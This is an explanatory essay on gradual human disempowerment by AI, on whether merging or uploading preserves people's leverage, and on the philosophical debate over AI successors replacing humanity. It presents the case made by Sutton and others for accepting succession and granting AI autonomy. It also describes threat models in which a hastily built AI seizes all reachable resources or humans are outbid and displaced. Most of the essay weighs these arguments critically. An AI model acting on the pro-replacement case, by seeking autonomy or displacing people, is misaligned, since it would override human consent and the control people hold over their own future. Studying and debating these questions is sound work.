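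Personal relationships with AI could make people more loyal to it or more hostile. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days. People who grow up with such bonds might defend AI as they would a friend, while others might feel restricted by an AI carer and rebel. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" fighting over whether to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues at least partly answer this in the original paper. They consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, but think this might not happen because companies and governments would use their growing power to weaken opposition. So they allow for resistance, but say little about how it might succeed.

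Timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed them, and workers who are no longer needed gain nothing by striking. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest in the early stages, when workers, taxpayers and soldiers still have something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about what happens if people wait. Uneven progress might not help for long either, because countries that held back could lose ground to those that didn't.

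Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also warns that societies might not adapt to AI as they did to past technologies, since AI could be cleverer than the people trying to adapt. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that humans would lose power smoothly, but the conflict he expects could also end badly.

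### Would merged humans keep their leverage?

If people lose influence because nobody needs them, merging might seem to be the answer, since a merged person could still do valuable work. But her leverage depends on what others would lose if she stopped, which can shrink even as the work she takes part in grows. Suppose the solicitor's firm earns these amounts from her and her AI:

| Stage | Solicitor and AI together | AI alone | What the firm loses if she leaves |
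|---|---|---|---|
| She does most of the work | £200,000 | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| The AI does most of the work | £500,000 | £480,000 | £20,000 |
| She slows the AI down | £900,000 | £1,000,000 | Nothing: it gains £100,000 |

By the last stage, her partnership with the AI is far more productive than when she started, but the firm would pay to be rid of her. Merging would probably only delay this stage, because the human share of the work tends to shrink as AI gets faster.

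She would keep her leverage for longer if her biological part contributed something that AI couldn't, such as judgement that clients trusted more. The firm would also need her, however slow she was, if the law required a human solicitor to approve court documents. But that protection would depend on a government that was itself coming to need people less.

She would also have to control the AI part of herself. If her supplier could switch it off, the supplier could decide whether she went on strike. If the AI part could change what she wanted, she might never wish to strike, however badly the firm treated her.

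Merging would protect people in general only if a large part of the population merged and was willing to use its leverage on behalf of those who hadn't. A government that relied on 10,000 merged officials and officers would have to keep those 10,000 people content, much as an oil state looks after its army and its elite. It would have no more reason than before to listen to everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues also mention the possibility of developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up. A delegate could negotiate for the solicitor without any change to her brain. It would not make her more necessary to her firm, but it could help her use whatever rights and property she still had, and she could get rid of it more easily than an implant.

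Uploading could leave her with less leverage than an implant would, because an employer might be able to copy her. If she refused to work on Tuesday, a firm that had saved a copy of her on Monday could run that copy, which wouldn't know about the dispute. Hanson's ems guard against the theft of their minds partly for this reason. If the law let her veto copies, she and all her existing copies could refuse together, but a rival lawyer's copies would be ready to replace them.

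Her vote would also be worth less. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly because ems run at such different speeds, and suggests that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. But a mind that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much to run, so those who could pay for more speed would get more votes.

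## Would it be bad if successors replaced humans?

If humans lost their leverage, the minds that took over might be happier, wiser and far more numerous than people have ever been. Some technologists think humanity should accept being replaced by such successors, or even be proud of it.

### Who wants successors?

People can predict that AI will replace humans with or without welcoming it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's children. He expected them to seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would have to be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us.

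Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In a July 2023 talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession and not resist it. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton also argued that year that granting autonomy to advanced AI might one day be desirable, and even necessary. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. These reasons support expecting succession, but they don't show that it would be good. He also allowed that the successors might be augmented humans.

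People often cite Google co-founder Larry Page as a supporter of replacement, but they rely on other people's accounts of his 2015 argument with Elon Musk. In Musk's version, reported in spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023), Musk asked how Page would make sure humanity was okay, and Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours a being just because of its species. In a New York Times account, Page expected humans to merge with machines and the best of many competing intelligences to win. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page considered digital life a natural and desirable next step. It seems fairly clear that Page welcomed digital minds, but much less clear that he wanted humans to disappear.

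Musk has moved from dreading that humans are a bootloader for AI to seeing some good in the role. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted that he hoped humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In July 2026, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he predicted that people might lose control of AI within ten years and become to it roughly what chimpanzees are to us, though he still thought extraordinary abundance for everyone was the most likely result. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning, saying humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. Humans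 could fill that role without being eliminated afterwards.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research company, sets a higher standard. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, and he opposes racing to build AI before anyone knows how to give it these qualities.

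### The argument for replacement

These people give different reasons, but the philosophical case goes roughly like this:

1. A future is good because of the minds in it and what they experience or achieve. Their species doesn't matter in itself.
2. Successors could experience or achieve far more than humans can.
3. So a future in which successors replaced humans could be better than one in which humans carried on.

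The first premise appeals to anyone who thinks pain is equally bad whoever feels it. *A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that future AIs will probably have moral status, and that running on silicon is an arbitrary reason to treat them worse. The second premise claims only that successors *could* do better, so the conclusion is limited too and doesn't justify replacing humans with whatever AI a company builds next.

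Supporters of replacement also have to explain why humans should not continue to exist alongside their successors. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the rest could let humans keep their planet while giving up almost nothing. The value of successors is therefore mainly a reason to have them as well as us.

Only a very strict view would still favour replacement. Utilitarians hold that we should produce as much well-being as possible, and human bodies are probably an inefficient way to do that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in "Being nicer than Clippy" (2024) that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would in theory turn everyone into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, and it would kill everyone for much the same reason.)

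### Three possible successors

In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a successor that is an unconscious optimiser. It kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no art, philosophy or experience. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more complex future in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has taken itself apart. This case suggests that complexity and intelligence are not enough to make a future good.

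Alexander expects even a paperclip maximiser to study physics, since that would help it make paperclips. Someone who values achievement more than experience might find a little value in that, but it's hard to see what would be good about a discovery that nobody ever enjoyed, understood or benefited from.

Successors might be happy but have alien interests. For example, they might feel intense joy in sorting pebbles by weight and care about nothing else. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about cases like this. One argued that joy is equally valuable whatever its source, and that discounting it because it doesn't come from art is like looking down on people who read genre novels. Another answered that joy is only a signal of what is good. On this view, joy naturally guides us toward creativity, learning and friendship, and a universe of pure bliss would contain the signal without the good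 things it is meant to indicate.

Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips. They are so productive that they come to own most of the world's resources, though everyone else still has plenty and nobody gets hurt. He thinks turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he insists that losing a fair competition to people with odd tastes is very different from being murdered, and wouldn't justify violence against them. The pebble-sorters would be a better result than the puppet shows, though perhaps still a disappointing one.

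The third successor keeps human loves and projects. It continues human scientists' search for cures, argues about justice, plays Bach and misses the people who are gone. Alexander's optimistic story is close to this, and he could accept the future it describes. AIs and cyborgs live peacefully with humans for a while, then settle the galaxy, remember us fondly and make art that we couldn't understand but that is still art.

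In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks AIs will largely share our social and moral concepts, even if they don't share our preferences, because they learn from human writing. That is plausible, but an AI could share our concepts without caring about what we care about, just as a con man can share his victims' moral concepts and still cheat them. Building a successor that did care would take deliberate work.

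Something would be lost even if the third successor replaced humans. Parents whose child has died don't feel that the birth of a kinder, cleverer child next door makes up for their loss. People love particular individuals, but under the first premise, only the amount of good in each mind matters.

### Would humanity have survived?

"Replacement" may be the wrong word for a successor this familiar. The philosopher Toby Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity. Hilary Greaves thinks our descendants evolving into another species would not in itself be a cause for concern. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli points out that anyone who widens the definition of humanity like this has to explain why it includes our descendants but not a dangerous AI. That explanation depends on what kind of beings we are.

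| What "we" are | A new species descended from us | Uploaded people | An AI with human loves and projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | Humanity is extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Living organisms of our species or a suitably related one | Survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Minds that need a biological brain | Survives, if their minds are enough like ours | Extinct | Extinct |
| Minds, whatever they run on | Survives, if their minds are enough like ours | Survives | Might survive |

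Sauchelli tests the biological accounts with an imagined emergency. The environment deteriorates until people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. They might later return to ordinary bodies. If we are living organisms, as those accounts hold, humanity would have died out in the meantime, which few people worried about extinction would accept. Those who reject that conclusion should probably think of us as minds. But if minds can run on anything, some exceptionally capable AIs might also count as part of humanity. Sauchelli doubts this because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

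Elizabeth Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity by what we value about it. She includes having a human body in that definition because it may matter to us that beings with such bodies continue to exist. Sauchelli replies that Finneron-Burns needs a better reason why this physical similarity *should* matter.

Counting an AI successor as human wouldn't mean that any particular person survived. Humanity already continues while nearly everyone in it dies over the course of a century. An AI that learned from everyone's writing wouldn't continue anyone's memories, and anyone it killed would still be dead even if philosophers classified it as human.

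### Would it wrong the people who are replaced?

Alexander asks what people should do if an alien fleet were coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks even Page would want humans to fight back. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than which side is superior.

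A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that we approve of resisting invaders largely because resistance deters future invasions. If AI replaced humanity, there would be no next time, so the reader thinks we should distrust our intuition that humans should resist. Deterrence explains part of this intuition but probably not all of it. Most people would think it wrong to kill the last members of an isolated tribe, even if no other tribe would ever hear about it.

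A better reply from defenders of successors is that nobody has to die early. Every generation gives way to another. Suppose everyone now alive lives a long and comfortable life, most people freely choose not to have children, and they leave the world to AI. The people who are never born can't complain, because they never exist. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

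The living might still lose something if successors replaced humans. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do matters to us partly because we expect other people to live after us. For example, a solicitor who campaigns to reform housing law for tenants she will never meet might not see the point if there were going to be no more tenants. A successor with human projects could continue some of her work, but it could not replace the future tenants she was campaigning for.

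It also matters why people stopped having children. If they couldn't afford a home because AI companies had outbid them for land, their not having children wouldn't mean they had consented to being replaced. Some people would certainly refuse to be the last generation, and a majority can't agree to extinction on their behalf. A replacement that respected everyone's consent would therefore have to leave room for humans who wanted to continue, so in practice it would be coexistence.

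### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

In "The Human Prejudice", published after his death in 2003, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended taking humanity's side. He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are more or less important than anything else, and thought our ethical thinking starts from what matters to us. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without us. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the right question to ask a philosopher who found their arguments convincing and wanted to help them.

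Peter Singer, who made the term "speciesism" widely known, has objected that racists could ask the same question. Williams had anticipated the comparison and argued that racists usually invent further reasons, such as claims about intelligence, because "he's white" doesn't sound like a reason for anything, whereas "she's a human being" is a perfectly intelligible reason to rescue someone. That seems right about how people talk, but it doesn't prove they are justified. A more modest defence compares humanity to a family. Parents may save their own child first without believing that other children matter less, but they must not harm the neighbours' children to give their own an advantage.

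Robin Hanson thinks fear of AI is largely fear of anyone different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, agrees that this is a danger but thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs fitting into a human economy to AIs having roughly human values. Being afraid of someone who wants to murder your children is not bigotry. Carlsmith is more troubled by Hanson's point that human values drift too. Even without AI, our descendants could come to care about things we would find horrifying or meaningless. If that risk would justify controlling what AIs value, it might also justify controlling what our descendants value, which sounds tyrannical.

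Hanson adds that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. But Carlsmith points out that almost everyone, including people we would find monstrous, is glad to have the values they ended up with. It would be more useful to ask whether the Greeks would be glad that values changed. Perhaps Aristotle, if someone explained to him why slavery is wrong, would be pleased that later generations abolished it. This suggests that, whatever species our successors are, we should hope for changes we would endorse if we understood them better. Hanson doubts that such understanding has driven much of the change in values so far.

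People can also oppose replacement without any special loyalty to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect that an AI built in a rush would take all the resources it could reach, leaving no room for humans, aliens or other AIs. Someone who likes variety therefore has a strong reason not to give such an AI unlimited power. This argument depends on their forecast, and someone who, like Hanson, expects AIs to be diverse and law-abiding could share their values but reject their conclusion.

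### What if nobody can tell whether they are conscious?

Successors, like uploads, might talk about their feelings even if they had none, so people could give up the world to minds that only seemed happy.

A supporter of replacement could reply that we can't prove other people are conscious either. But other people have brains like ours and came about in the same way, whereas an AI's fluent talk may come only from its training on human writing. Carlsmith suspects that our concept of consciousness may not withstand scrutiny, and imagines aliens who deny us rights because we lack whatever they consider essential. He would therefore extend tolerance to sophisticated AIs without waiting for proof that they are conscious. This is a good reason not to mistreat AIs, but a much weaker reason to replace humans with them.

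The uncertainty also favours waiting. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of flourishing successors is worth 10 and an empty one is worth 0. If there is a 30% chance that the successors would flourish, replacing humanity now has an expected value of:

0.3 × 10 = 3

This is better than 1, so someone who accepted the argument for replacement might want to go ahead. But suppose that a century of research would settle the question, and that the delay would cost 1% of the successors' value. People could then hand over only if the answer was good, and carry on otherwise:

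0.3 × 9.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.67

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that research would succeed, humanity would survive the wait and nobody would build the successors anyway. It also treats people as if they could be traded for better minds, which many critics reject. Still, it shows that even someone who would be happy to see humans replaced has little reason to hurry. Alexander similarly doesn't expect to be comfortable leaving the future to the AIs we get by default, and he wants people to do the work of making ones he would trust with it.

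### Who would decide?

Torres criticises merging and uploading on political grounds, asking who will own the computers that digital minds run on and who will be allowed to join. Torres predicts that technology billionaires will never let ordinary people in, and cites Douglas Rushkoff's claim that the billionaires want to upload themselves to escape a world they are destroying. Uploads would differ so much from biological humans that Torres classes them as a new species, "digital posthumans". If Torres is right, humanity's successors would be a rich minority and whatever they chose to build.

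The prediction about access may be wrong. Companies usually make more money by selling to millions of people than by keeping them out, and a government could pay for those who couldn't afford it. But wider access would not resolve the question about ownership, because an upload depends entirely on whoever runs the computer, and it would not give people who dislike the project a say in it. Torres quotes Sam Altman as saying in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, and contrasts this with his earlier writing. Whatever his real view, a few executives should not be able to settle the matter by changing their minds.

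Someone who favours successors could accept all of this and ask for a fairer process. The argument for replacement is about which minds would be valuable, and it could be correct even if the people promoting it were selfish. But the process affects what the successors are like. Successors built by a company to earn money might be very different from ones that a society designed because it wanted them to flourish.

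### Is merging a middle way?

In a 2017 essay, Altman presents merging as the alternative to replacement. He writes that humanity can either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". If people became part of the successors, the successors would not be replacing them.

Alexander doubts that humans will merge with AI by default. He notes that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to because it's a terrible idea. Merging would require rewiring so much of a person's brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still theirs. He also expects merged people to lag behind AI, so perhaps only a few eccentric rich people would bother.

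If he is wrong and merging becomes common, humans could still be replaced, but more slowly. Each generation could outsource a little more of its thinking, as Bostrom's uploads did, until nothing human was left. No single generation would see the whole change, and the result could still be any of the three successors, including the unconscious one.

Continuity and consent could make it something better, in different ways. With continuity, the solicitor's memories and commitments shape whatever comes next, so she has a stake in the future and isn't leaving it to strangers. But if somebody forced the merger on her, continuity would be no comfort, and might only mean that she lived to regret it. With consent but no continuity, she would be leaving the future to others, as people leave money to a charity. That can be admirable, provided she knows that she won't be part of that future herself.

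If a person chose to merge with AI and the merger carried their commitments forward, it would be much more like growing up than like being replaced. But they can only choose for themselves. If a billion people merged and the rest could no longer afford land or food, the rest would have been replaced just as surely as by a machine with no human part. Merging would be a middle way only if people who refused could also live well, have children and pass the same choice on to them.
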